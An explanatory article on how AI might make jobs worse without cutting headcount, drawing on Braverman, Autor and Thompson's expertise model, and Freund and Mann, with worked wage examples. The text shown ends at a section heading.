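# Fungible AI operators: how AI could downgrade jobs without cutting headcount

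## What is the claim, and what does a count of jobs leave out?

Most public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) and work concerns how many jobs AI will destroy or create, and how fast. Another claim is that AI could leave as many people in work as before but make their jobs worse. It could do this by turning skilled jobs into supervised ones in which workers run and check machines, which almost anyone can learn to do. "Fungible AI operator" is a descriptive label for a worker in that position ("fungible" means interchangeable). The term is not established in economics, although economists have studied most of what it describes.

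In *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson predicts that the most likely result of AI is "a quiet degradation of the quality of the jobs that remain", rather than a collapse of employment or a productivity utopia. A more modest claim is only that this can happen in some occupations, and that employment figures would not show it.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

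The argument depends on the difference between a task and a job, which economists treat as a bundle of tasks. Radiology is the usual example. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that radiologists not only read X-rays but also consult with patients, coordinate with other physicians, manage staff and document findings. Ten years ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they could. Matt Robinson reports in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* that the US regulator has now cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that hospitals are short of radiologists.

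A job can survive while the work it involves changes considerably. Job redesign changes which tasks make up a job, who decides how to do them, or what skill they require. In *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) separate four levels: the task, the job, the occupation (a class of similar jobs across employers) and the labour-market outcome (employment, wages or working conditions in aggregate). They criticise commentators for predicting labour-market outcomes directly from what AI can do in a task, without considering the job and occupation levels, where the redesign takes place.

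Tasks also differ in how many people can do them. Expertise is the ability to do specialised tasks that most people cannot do without training. It raises the pay of those who have it and keeps others out of the work. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, who once had to know the local streets. Satellite navigation automated that knowledge, and he said this led to lower wages and many more drivers. Labour is commoditized in this way when output comes to depend less on who does the work, so workers compete more on price. A worker is interchangeable if the employer can replace them with another at little cost or loss of output.

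An operator role is a job that consists mainly of running, feeding and checking an AI system within set procedures. Olson's examples, from a book by the journalist Sarah O'Connor, include subtitle translators who now edit AI output and truck drivers who oversee self-driving vehicles. The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) uses an older term, "supervisory control", for overseeing a process instead of carrying it out by hand. Airline pilots and utility operators already work this way, and the Center notes that such jobs vary widely in quality and pay. The claim concerns operators whom employers can replace easily, and not all operators fit that description. An airline cannot replace a pilot with someone who has had three weeks' training, however much of the flight the autopilot handles.

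Job deskilling means that a job requires less skill, whatever the person in it can do. It is easy to confuse with skill loss, which means that a person can do less unaided because of lack of practice. In translation, for example, *post-editing* (repairing machine-translated drafts) has moved from the fringe of the language industry to its centre, according to *From Producing to Validating* (2026). When an experienced translator switches to post-editing, her job immediately requires less skill. She can still translate as well as before, though she may not be able to after five years.

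Discretion is the worker's freedom to decide how, when and in what order to do the work. Job quality is what a job offers its holder, including pay, security, discretion, pace, prospects and meaning.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows. Each step can fail while the others hold.

1. AI takes over the tasks that needed expertise. Which tasks those are depends on the occupation: Autor and Thompson observe that proofreading is expert work for an editorial assistant and inexpert work for a professor. The premise is false wherever AI takes the simple tasks and leaves the hard ones, as accounting software did when it absorbed filing and basic arithmetic and left clerks with the complex reconciliation. A single tool can have both effects. Autor and Thompson expect code generators to relieve senior engineers of boilerplate, and to take from junior engineers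 the basic programming that made them worth hiring.

2. Employers keep people to run, check and answer for the system. They may do so because the system makes mistakes, because customers want a person, or because the law requires one, as it does in India for the sign-off on a statutory audit. The premise fails if AI can do the work unsupervised, or if one person can supervise what many used to do. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes four cashiers who give way to four checkout kiosks and a single employee to oversee them. That employee has an operator role, but headcount has fallen by three. The premise could also hold for a few years and then fail: *From Producing to Validating* presents checking work as a trap, because each improvement in the machine leaves less to correct.

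3. More people can do what remains. The model in Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, makes this precise. Workers stand on a single ladder of expertise. Each can do every task at or below their own rung and none above it, and each must do all the tasks in the job that machines have not taken. The hardest remaining task therefore sets the bar for entry, and if AI removes that task the bar drops to the next hardest. It stays up if judging the machine's output takes as much knowledge as producing it did, if running the system well is itself a scarce skill, or if a licence shuts newcomers out whatever they can do. Autor and Thompson expect medical guilds to try to stop nurse practitioners from taking on diagnosis with AI's help.

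4. Employers can replace workers more cheaply. Replacing someone costs money for recruitment and training, and output while the newcomer learns. A larger pool of capable outsiders usually lowers that cost, but it need not. An insurance assessor may know which local garages inflate their bills, and severance terms or a union agreement can make a departure expensive however simple the work has become. Where such costs dominate, the premise is false even if thousands of people could do the job.

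5. Pay, discretion or prospects therefore fall. This is a claim about cause, and it can be wrong in two ways. Employers might compete for workers, or share the gains from higher output, so that nothing gets worse. Or pay might fall for a reason unrelated to replacement. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) contains a model in which AI lowers human wages without reducing employment, because copies of the AI expand output and push down its price. A pay cut from that source would not show that workers had become interchangeable. Why ease of replacement should hold down the pay of people who now produce more is a question of bargaining power.

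6. Headcount, the number of people employed, records none of this. The premise would be false if people refused the worse jobs, since vacancies would then stand open and the count would fall. A count can also move the wrong way. Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations between 1980 and 2018. Inventory clerks saw their wages fall by 13% while their employment rose by 175%; accounting clerks saw their wages rise by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Someone who had only the employment figures would probably have guessed that inventory clerks had done better.

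The inventory clerks raise a difficulty for the usual form of the claim, because headcount should rise, not stay the same, when lower requirements let more people in. Autor and Thompson separate two effects. When an occupation loses tasks, there is less work to do and employment falls, as it does when demand drops. Losing expertise raises employment because more people qualify, which is similar to an increase in the supply of workers. AI that takes over expert tasks does both at once, and the two effects can cancel, so headcount can stay flat even when the work changes a lot.

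Little in the six premises is specific to AI. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) draws on Marx and his successors, who describe workers as interchangeable machine-tenders who lose bargaining power as they lose their monopoly on expertise. It also draws on critics who reply that new machines create demand for new skills.

### A worked example

A hypothetical insurer employs 100 people to assess claims. Each earns $30 an hour and works 1,800 hours a year, so the annual wage bill is $5.4 million. A new assessor takes a year to learn the work. The insurer then installs an AI system that reads each claim, compares it with the policy and drafts a decision. The assessors review the draft, send out the decision and are responsible for it. Training now takes three weeks. The insurer keeps existing staff at $30 an hour but offers new hires $22. Whenever someone leaves, it hires one replacement.

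| Staff replaced so far | Headcount | Average hourly pay | Annual wage bill | Change in wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $30.00 | $5,400,000 | none |
| 30 | 100 | $27.60 | $4,968,000 | −8% |
| 100 | 100 | $22.00 | $3,960,000 | −27% |

Each replacement saves the insurer $14,400 a year ($8 an hour for 1,800 hours). Headcount is 100 in every row. No incumbent took a pay cut, so average pay fell only because lower-paid workers replaced higher-paid ones.

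The cost of losing an assessor has changed far more than the wage. Suppose, for simplicity, that a trainee produces nothing until trained. Before the AI system, a departure cost the insurer a year of a trainee's pay, or $54,000 if trainees earned the full rate. Now it costs three weeks' pay at $22 an hour, or about $2,300. An assessor who asks for a raise or turns down a weekend shift is now in a weaker bargaining position, although her payslip is the same.

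The steady headcount in this example is an assumption that needs justifying. If the AI halves the time each claim takes, 100 people can process twice as many claims. The insurer will keep all 100 only if it has more claims to process, wants each one checked more thoroughly, or must by law assign a person to every file. Otherwise, it will cut jobs, as in Tawil's checkout example.

It is also hard to tell who has lost. The incumbents earn what they earned before. A newcomer who leaves a shop job at $17 an hour gains $5 an hour and enters an occupation that used to require a year's training she didn't have. The losers are the people who would have had these jobs at $30, and nobody can identify them. The job pays less than it did, but if a survey asked everyone in the office whether their employer had cut their pay, nobody would say yes. For reasons like these, Autor and Thompson decline to call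 lower barriers and lower pay either good or bad in themselves.

### Outcomes that headcount omits

Pay in the office fell while hours stayed fixed, but the insurer could instead have cut hours and kept hourly pay fixed. If it had kept all 100 people at $30 an hour and cut each to 1,440 hours a year, every assessor would earn 20% less. Headcount and hourly pay would not change, so detecting the loss requires a separate measure of hours.

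A count of jobs also leaves out starting pay, which is the first thing to change in the example and the only part of pay that the insurer sets differently. Existing employees' pay can hold steady for years after starting pay drops. It can also fall later in real terms, without an open pay cut, if raises stop and inflation continues.

Pace can change even when all of these stay fixed. Suppose an assessor used to close 12 files a day, and the insurer now expects 20. Her hourly pay and hours are the same, but she earns 40% less per file. Whether her day is worse depends on which tasks the AI took over. Closing 20 files may be easier than closing 12 was if the AI does the typing and policy look-ups, but it may be much harder if the AI handles the easy files and leaves her only the disputes.

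Discretion can also change independently of pay. Before the change, an assessor decided which file to open first, whether to ring the claimant, and when to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The insurer could now use software to order the queue and require assessors to give a written reason for every departure from the draft. Alternatively, it could let assessors decide when to use the AI, and their discretion would rise in the same year that starting pay fell. Neither arrangement follows from the technology, and the wage bill would be the same under both.

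The incumbents' jobs may be less secure, even though their contracts are as strong as before, because the insurer now gains $14,400 a year from each one who leaves. If the insurer acted on this, headcount would not show it, since it measures only hires minus departures. It would be the same after 30 dismissals and 30 hires, 30 retirements and 30 hires, or a year in which nobody joined or left. Prospects may change too, since the old year of training may have been the first step toward handling large or contested claims. Three weeks of training may lead to the same work if the insurer creates a path to it, or may lead to no advancement.

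Some of these outcomes can improve while others get worse. An assessor hired at $22 might have more discretion, steadier hours and a lighter workload than her predecessor at $30. Calling the job "worse" overall requires deciding how much each outcome counts, and workers will weigh them differently. The claim is easiest to test if one specifies which outcome is supposed to fall.

### Mass unemployment and broad benefit

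Two better-known positions dominate the debate. The first is that AI may put large numbers of people out of work. Its most prominent holder is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who warned in 2025 that within five years AI could wipe out one in two junior office jobs and raise the unemployment rate to between 10% and 20%. His more recent *Policy on the AI Exponential* is milder in tone. In it he sees "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite all efforts to prevent it, and suggests that this may be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thought. He calls the prospect undesirable and dangerous, and proposes wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs.

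Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, expects AI to benefit workers broadly. "The tasks are gonna be automated, but our jobs purpose remain," he said in September 2026, and he predicted that everyone would be "supercharged" (IANS, *AI will not wipe out jobs*, 2026). He also expects AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, with skilled trades among those that gain jobs (Fore, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*, 2026).

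The downgrading claim combines Huang's view that automating tasks need not abolish a job with Amodei's view that AI can substitute for abilities people spent years acquiring. It differs from Amodei's warning in that employers would still want people, and from Huang's optimism in that those people would have worse jobs. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which Fortune (2026) presented as a rebuttal of Amodei. The lack of a rise is evidence against an early wave of mass unemployment, but it cannot settle the disagreement with Huang, because it is equally likely whether jobs are getting better or worse.

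Summaries of the debate tend to leave out job quality. Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, sorts opinion into the alarmed, the patient and the excited, and traces their differences to two disputes: how fast AI will advance and spread, and how strongly it will create new jobs. Settling both would not show whether the jobs were any good. The economist David Autor, Thompson's co-author, is hard to place in one of these groups. Tawil counts him among the excited, as a conditional optimist, because he thinks AI could help people without elite training do more expert work. Yet in a January 2026 interview, excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Autor says his concern is the "devaluation of expertise", not a shortage of jobs. He also describes how better tools could let nurses and X-ray technicians take on more skilled work.

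Amodei himself has lately described how jobs could remain. In remarks quoted by Olson, he says that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%, which expands to fill the working day. The 10% figure doesn't show which tasks are left. A senior engineer might still design the system and a claims assessor might still approve drafts, and on Autor and Thompson's account their pay would move in opposite directions.

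## Has automation downgraded jobs before without shrinking them?

Economists and sociologists were arguing about which tasks machines leave to people long before the current wave of AI. The best-known pessimistic account is Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman had worked as a coppersmith and in other metal trades before he went into publishing. He noticed that commentators said modern work needed ever more education, but also complained that employers had divided it into petty operations. He thought the complaint was closer to the truth.

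### Braverman and Taylor

Braverman's explanation was that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. He took the principle from Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management" around 1900. In the machine shops where Taylor started out, the machinists knew how fast to run a lathe and how deep to cut, and their managers mostly did not. Taylor believed this let the machinists set their own pace. He spent about 26 years on metal-cutting experiments and turned the results into tables and slide rules that a planning office could use to write instructions for each job. Braverman saw this as a general method in which managers collect what the workers know, move the decisions into an office, and use their monopoly of knowledge to specify every operation and how long it should take. Managers can do all of this without a machine, although they can also build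 the instructions into one.

Braverman borrowed his account of the savings from Charles Babbage, the English mathematician and computing pioneer, who wrote about factories in 1832. Someone who does a whole job must be able to do its hardest part, so the employer pays the rate for that part all day. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and two of them need a craftsman at $40 an hour while anyone could do the other eight at $15. Hiring the craftsman for all ten hours costs $400, but hiring him for two and a labourer for eight costs $200. Babbage estimated that pins would cost nearly four times as much to make if the most skilled pin-maker did every step. Braverman added that workers who know only part of the process are easier to replace, which weakens their bargaining position.

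Braverman did not expect degraded occupations to shrink. His chapter on office work describes how typists, filing clerks and keypunch operators replaced the clerk of the 1870s, who might keep a firm's books and know most of its business. The United States had fewer than 100,000 clerical workers in 1870 and about 14 million in 1970. By his account, clerks lost their clear pay advantage over manual workers during the same period.

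### Numerically controlled machine tools

The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) follows the argument through the history of numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, at first on punched tape. Before these tools, a machinist read the drawing, planned the cuts and guided the tool. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed numerical control around 1950 with money from the US Air Force. A programmer in an office could now plan the cuts, and the person at the machine was an operator who loaded the metal, started the tape and watched.

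Noble described a rival method, record-playback, in which a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements and then repeated them. This also automated production, but it relied on the machinist's skill for every new part. General Electric had a working version in the late 1940s. Noble argued that managers passed it over partly because it left control of the work on the shop floor. There were also technical reasons. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curved surfaces that hardly anyone could cut by hand, so a machinist would have had little to record.

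The new machines also required more skill than their promoters had hoped. Tapes contained errors, tools wore down and castings varied, so a shop produced a lot of scrap if its operators could not tell when to step in. Many employers kept assigning experienced machinists to the machines. In 1968, General Electric began a pilot scheme at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, in which machinists took over much of the planning. Management ended the scheme in the 1970s, and Noble thought it did so to protect its own authority.

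### Objections to the deskilling thesis

Critics such as the sociologist Paul Attewell objected that Braverman had generalised from trades in decline. Braverman's standard of comparison was the all-round craftsman, who was never a typical worker. Many of the people who took the new factory and office jobs came from farm labour or domestic service and had no craft to lose. The sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed the American evidence in 1983 and found that studies of the whole workforce showed little net change in skill, or a slight rise, while studies of single trades more often showed a fall.

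Part of the difference comes from new occupations. Numerical control created jobs for programmers and maintenance technicians, and a history that follows only machinists leaves them out. Braverman argued that such groups were small and that employers would soon divide their work too. He cited computing as an example, with a few systems analysts at the top and many keypunch operators at the bottom. He was wrong about the numbers, since professional and technical employment kept growing for decades.

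Braverman also said little about how workers responded, and he admitted that he had deliberately left their organisation and attitudes out of the book. Andrew Friedman replied in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that employers often find close control too expensive because workers resist it, and that they give some groups discretion in return for cooperation. Michael Burawoy, who took a job as a machine operator in a Chicago engine plant, described in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) how workers there had made a game of beating the piece rates, which gave them some control over their day and also kept output up.

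These objections count strongly against a general law that industry lowers skill, but less against the claim that it does so in particular occupations, which the case studies record.

The fear is much older than Braverman. *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now* (Shiller, 2019) traces it through two centuries of economics and newspapers. In 1785 a Connecticut farmer explained in print that he had kept his land, although the work could be dull, because owning it made him independent. The economist David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his main work in 1821, because he had come to think that machines could raise owners' income while making labourers worse off. In 1890 Alfred Marshall predicted that machines would take over any manufacturing operation that people repeat in exactly the same way. He thought monotonous work did serious harm only when life outside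 the factory was monotonous too. By 1966 Herbert Simon was asking what would happen to the jobs of doctors, company presidents and professors.

The stories Shiller collects show that people have long feared automation would downgrade their work, but they don't establish whether that fear was justified. It was justified for hand-loom weavers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) cites research finding that the less-skilled operators of the Industrial Revolution's power looms earned half as much as the artisan weavers before them.

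### A model of when jobs lose expertise

*Expertise* (2025) offers a rule, which Braverman's critics lacked, for telling which occupations should change as the weavers' did. Autor and Thompson's full model adds generic tasks, such as boxing light items or greeting customers, to the ladder of expertise. Anyone can do these tasks, machines never take them over, and every occupation contains some. Automation starts with the expert tasks that require the least expertise and moves up from there.

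Write *e* for a worker's expertise, φ for the hardest task in an occupation, and *I* for the rung that automation has reached, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A worker can hold the job if

φ ≤ max(*e*, *I*),

which means that either she or a machine can do its hardest task. Take an occupation whose hardest task sits at 0.6, in a workforce spread evenly along the ladder. The table follows it as automation advances, using the mix of generic and expert tasks that Autor and Thompson assume in their own illustrations.

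| Automation has reached | Share of the job's tasks done by machine | Share of workers who qualify | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 33% | 40% | rising | steady |
| 0.59 | 49% | 40% | rising | steady |
| 0.60 | 50% | 100% | drops to the rate for unskilled jobs | jumps |
| 0.70 | 50% | 100% | rising again | slowly falling |

As automation rises from 0.40 to 0.59, machines take over the easier tasks and each worker produces more. Pay rises because outsiders still can't do the hardest part. At 0.60, machines take over the last task that requires expertise, so anyone can do the job. Newcomers enter until it pays no more than other jobs that require no expertise. Pay then recovers as the whole economy becomes more productive, and some workers leave for occupations that lost their expertise more recently.

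Someone in this job would get years of raises and then a sharp pay cut as the same technology kept advancing. Rising pay in the early years of AI is therefore weak evidence that an occupation is safe. Incumbents lose, while newcomers gain because they could not have had the job before. In the model, automation always raises total output but always leaves someone worse off.

The results depend on how customers respond to lower prices. Autor and Thompson assume that when an occupation's output gets cheaper, people spend more on it in total, so higher productivity never destroys the demand for its workers. That extra spending keeps employment from falling as machines take over tasks.

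Autor and Thompson also assume that employers can't split up the tasks left after automation, whereas in Braverman's account employers lower pay by moving the hard tasks to an office. In *Expertise*, each worker must do everything that remains, so automating the easy tasks leaves a job that fewer people can do. Autor and Thompson do not model why one worker must do all these tasks, but they give the example of travel expenses. Professionals file their own claims, although the work takes no expertise, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. Braverman's account may be the better guide where tasks are easier to separate.

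### Measuring expertise by its vocabulary

To test the model, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to measure how much expertise each task requires. People who often deal with a concept coin a short word for it, which outsiders rarely encounter. "Elasticity" is uncommon and appears mostly in economics, so it signals expertise. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it appears in law, medicine, journalism and fiction, so it signals much less.

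The scores come from a guide to word frequencies in American educational texts, which covers about 140,000 words. It combines how often a word appears with how widely it is spread across subjects. The scale is logarithmic, so "luminance", at 30.5, is roughly a thousand times rarer than "color", at 61.0. Autor and Thompson reversed the scale so that rare words score high, averaged the words in each task, and then averaged the tasks in each occupation. Old-fashioned words such as "mop" came out as expert, so they corrected the scores with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know.

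The measure predicts pay. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on expertise than another paid about 16% more in 1980 and about 31% more in 2018, in logarithmic terms. Electricians score about 1.3 standard deviations above proofreaders. Roughly half of the 2018 gap remains after accounting for workers' education. Some scores are hard to believe. Dental assistants rank as more expert than computer scientists, who earn over twice as much, and executives score low because their job descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

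Autor and Thompson tracked how jobs changed by comparing two government catalogues of job tasks, from 1977 and 2018. The later one describes the same work in different words, so they used a language model to represent each task as a point in space and counted two tasks as the same if their points were close together. They could then list the tasks each occupation had lost, kept and gained. File clerks, for instance, lost keypunch work and gained data entry. Dispatchers lost the expert work of rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits. Proofreaders no longer had to place the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, so their remaining work was harder on average.

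### The estimates

Autor and Thompson matched these changes to pay and employment in 303 occupations that cover US civilian employment. The table shows the size of each relationship per decade, relative to other occupations. The expertise rows hold the number of tasks fixed, and the tasks row holds expertise fixed.

| Change in the occupation over a decade | Hourly pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
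| Expertise falls by 0.1 standard deviations | about −1.8% | about +5% |
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | about +1.8% | about −5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | about +3.3% | about +14% |

The effects on pay and employment are in the directions the model predicts, but they are modest. An occupation that lost 0.1 standard deviations of expertise every decade from 1980 to 2018 would have ended with pay about 6% lower, and employment about 20% higher, than if its expertise had held steady. Changes in expertise account for only around 4% of the variation in pay growth between occupations, after controlling for broad occupational group and number of tasks.

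Who took the lower pay matters for the downgrading claim. Employers might have paid the same people less, or replaced them with cheaper recruits, as the insurer with the AI system does when its assessors leave. Autor and Thompson found signs of both, but their estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed.

A correlation between tasks and pay could also arise because pay affects tasks, for example if employers in badly paid occupations stop assigning difficult work. To get better evidence that tasks affect pay, Autor and Thompson used the fact that computers were good at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977 and two-thirds of those that disappeared by 2018. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if all its routine tasks vanished, based only on its tasks in 1977. Relative pay later fell in occupations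 where the calculation showed a loss of expertise and rose where it showed a gain.

The matching result for employment is weaker. In the full sample, this test finds no clear relationship between predicted expertise and headcount. A relationship appears only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations whose employment collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and lathe and milling machine operators. Their reason is that the model assumes some tasks always remain for people, which was hardly true of these jobs. But lathe and milling work is the trade Noble wrote about. Automation and foreign competition cut its headcount drastically after 1980, so it is not an example of downgrading without job loss.

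The averages also count against Braverman's view. Between 1980 and 2018, expertise requirements rose very slightly across the US workforce and rose in ten of twelve broad occupational groups. The largest increase was in clerical work, which he used as evidence that office work was being degraded. The typists and keypunch operators he described largely disappeared, and the clerical jobs that survived came to require somewhat more expertise.

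### Two kinds of clerk

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work in 1980 that computers could learn to do. Most forecasts based on exposure to automation would have treated them alike. Autor and Thompson give these figures, with pay in constant dollars:

| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 |
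| Inventory clerks, number employed | 538,000 | 1.48 million |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks earned $1.23 an hour more than accounting clerks in 1980, but $5.74 less by 2018. Software had left accounting clerks with the expert part of their work, while computers had taken over the harder part of the inventory clerks' job, pricing and compiling inventories, leaving them to count, stock and weigh.

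The two occupations together employed about 2.2 million people in 1980 and 2.6 million in 2018. An analyst who saw only the total would have concluded that computers had not harmed clerks.

The inventory clerk is the closest historical match to the fungible operator, because technology removed the expert tasks and pay fell, but the job survived. However, headcount nearly tripled rather than staying level. Some of that increase came from growth in total US employment, which rose by more than half over the same years, but inventory clerks also became a larger share of the workforce.

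The case of accounting clerks is less certain. Their numbers may have fallen because the work required more expertise and fewer people qualified. Alternatively, software may have made each clerk so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Autor and Thompson accept that the second explanation is plausible, although they assume in their model that it doesn't happen.

An occupation can grow for decades during automation before it shrinks. Steele and Cruz recount that the number of US bank tellers grew between 1975 and 2010, even as cash machines spread, because banks opened more branches and had tellers sell financial products. They add that selling investments on commission is a very different job from cashing cheques, and that teller jobs fell by two-thirds after customers began banking on their phones. Anyone who judged the effect of automation by the growing number of tellers in 2005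 would have missed both the change in the work and the later decline.

### Winners and losers in the same occupation

In the ladder model, everyone in an occupation earns the same. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, workers have a separate level of skill for each task, so two people with the same job title and the same pay can be good at different things.

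A worker's pay depends on her skill at each task, weighted by the share of her time the job gives to it. When a machine takes over a task, its weight goes to zero and the remaining tasks expand in proportion to fill the time. In the example Freund and Mann use, an occupation starts with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on four tasks. After automation of the first, the others rise to 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. The effect of this shift on a worker's (log) pay is

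weight of the automated task × (her average skill at the remaining tasks − her skill at the automated task).

Ana and Ben are two hypothetical workers in that occupation. Ana is excellent at the task the machine will take over, with a skill of 1.0, but weak at the rest, with 0.2. Ben has no particular skill at that task, with a score of 0, but scores 0.45 on everything else. Before automation, both have a weighted skill of 0.36 (0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 for Ana, and 0.8 × 0.45 for Ben). Afterwards, Ana's is 0.20 and Ben's is 0.45. Her pay falls by about 15% and his rises by about 9%, before any change in the productivity or price of the occupation's output, which would affect them equally. Average pay in the occupation would fall by 3%.

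Freund and Mann sorted some 19,000 official task descriptions into 38 groups and inferred people's skills from the jobs and pay recorded in a US survey that began in 1979. They then assumed that language models would automate the share of each group that an earlier study had rated as fully automatable. Under that assumption, workers in moderately exposed occupations gained on average because they could concentrate on what they did best, while those in highly exposed occupations lost because machines took over that work. The return to social and manual skills rose, and the return to analytical skills fell.

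People who stayed in highly exposed occupations had both the largest gains and the largest losses. In the 2025 version of the study, Freund and Mann describe how office and administrative workers who specialize in processing information lose pay and leave, while those who deal with customers or coordinate others stay and gain. The 2026 results add a group who lose pay but stay. Freund and Mann call them "trapped" because the occupations they would most naturally move to reward the same skills and have lost value too. The changed occupations also attract newcomers with better-suited skills.

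Here the downgrading claim applies to individual workers, so some can be downgraded while their colleagues do better. The result is a projection of what would follow from one pattern of automation. It doesn't cover unemployment, because everyone in the model always has a job. Lower-paid workers gain slightly more than higher-paid ones, mainly because analytical skill is concentrated among the higher-paid, so inequality falls in this scenario even though many experts are harmed.

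### Job postings after ChatGPT

The economist Bouke Klein Teeselink and his co-author Daniel Carey tested the expertise prediction on hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations where AI could automate many of the tasks. Wages moved in the directions *Expertise* would suggest. They rose where AI could do the less-skilled parts of a job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and leave the harder parts, such as difficult employee disputes. Wages fell where AI could do the specialised parts, as with junior software engineers.

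In *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink told Singh (2026) that he and Carey compared jobs with the same number of exposed tasks, looking at whether AI could do the hard tasks or the easy ones. Any difference in pay therefore can't come from one job having more exposed tasks than another. He called the result early evidence. Steele and Cruz describe a slight wage gain, over two and a half years, for jobs with exposed low-skill tasks.

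The study measures exposure by what AI could do, so some of the employers behind these postings may not have automated anything. Postings fell more in countries where the law makes dismissal difficult, probably because firms hesitate to hire people they may not need later, King's College London suggests. Such caution would reduce postings even if the work had not changed. Postings also cover only openings and the pay offered to new hires, so they cannot show whether the number of people in a downgraded occupation has grown, as it did for inventory clerks, or what has happened to those already in the job.

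Whether headcount grows depends a good deal on demand. Klein Teeselink gives the example of a freelance researcher who sells ten reports a year at $10,000 each. If AI halves the time a report takes, competition may halve the price. If customers then buy more than twice as many reports, the world will need more researchers than before. Otherwise, it will need the same number or fewer. He says economists know little about which occupations would see demand rise that much.

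### Which tasks will AI take?

Applying the expertise framework to the future requires a list of the tasks that AI will remove from each job. The tests on past data started from lists of tasks that had already disappeared, or from routine tasks, which computers had been removing for decades. No comparable record exists for AI. Autor and Thompson acknowledge in their later essay that it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive or struggle.

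Forecasts of which jobs are most exposed to AI disagree. Steele and Cruz compared six. The most exposed occupation is telephone operator in one, genetic counsellor in another, and wastewater treatment plant operator in a third, which was based on the text of AI patents. Forecasts published since 2020 agree more closely, and in most of them well-paid, complex jobs are more exposed. They don't show whether AI will take the hard parts of those jobs or the easy ones.

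In most uses of these forecasts, an error makes the predicted effect too large or too small, but here it can reverse the prediction. If AI takes over drafting contracts and an analyst has classed drafting as the easy part of a junior lawyer's work, the framework predicts higher pay and fewer lawyers. If drafting was actually the hard part, it predicts lower pay and more lawyers. Autor's hope that AI will spread expert work more widely depends on the same uncertain judgements.

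The consultancy PwC has nonetheless tried to sort the whole job market, drawing on Klein Teeselink and Carey's method. Its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* estimates that AI lowers the expertise required in about half of advertised jobs worldwide, including medical secretaries and IT systems administrators, and raises it in about a quarter. Those shares would change with a different list of exposed tasks, and they leave out tasks that don't exist yet. More than three-quarters of the tasks that US occupations gained between 1977 and 2018 involved abstract work such as analysis and problem-solving, and a forecaster in 1977 could not have listed most of them.

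## Why might interchangeable workers be paid less even when they produce more?

In Autor and Thompson's model, a job that loses its last expert task pays less because newcomers crowd into it. Pay can also fall before any newcomer arrives. Employers and workers bargain, openly or tacitly, over how to divide the money a job brings in, and an employer who can easily find someone else has less reason to agree to higher pay. AI that makes a worker more productive pushes her pay up, but it also pushes her pay down if it makes her easier to replace.

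### A bargaining illustration

A simple formula can illustrate the two effects, although it does not estimate any real wage:

w = b + β(y − b + k)

Here *w* is the wage, *b* is what the worker could get elsewhere (her outside option), *y* is the value of what she produces, and *k* is the cost of replacing her, spread over the time she would have stayed. The amount in brackets is what she and the employer would together lose if she left. She receives her outside option plus a share β of that amount.

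| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside option (*b*) | 40 | 40 |
| Bargaining share (β) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output (*y*) | 100 | 110 |
| Replacement cost (*k*) | 30 | 2 |
| **Wage (*w*)** | **85** | **76** |
| Left for the employer (*y* − *w*) | 15 | 34 |

Her output rises by 10%, but her wage falls by about 11%, from 85 to 76. If she had stayed as hard to replace as before, her wage would have risen by 5 to 90, so becoming easier to replace lowers it by 14.

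As long as *b* and β hold steady, pay falls whenever the replacement cost drops by more than output rises. The workers most at risk are therefore those who were hardest to replace. A worker who was already easy to replace, with *k* starting at 5, would have seen her wage rise from 72.50 to 76. Any loss in pay is limited because *k* cannot fall below zero. If *k* stays at 2, further gains in output raise the wage, which returns to 85 once output reaches 128.

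### Standardized jobs

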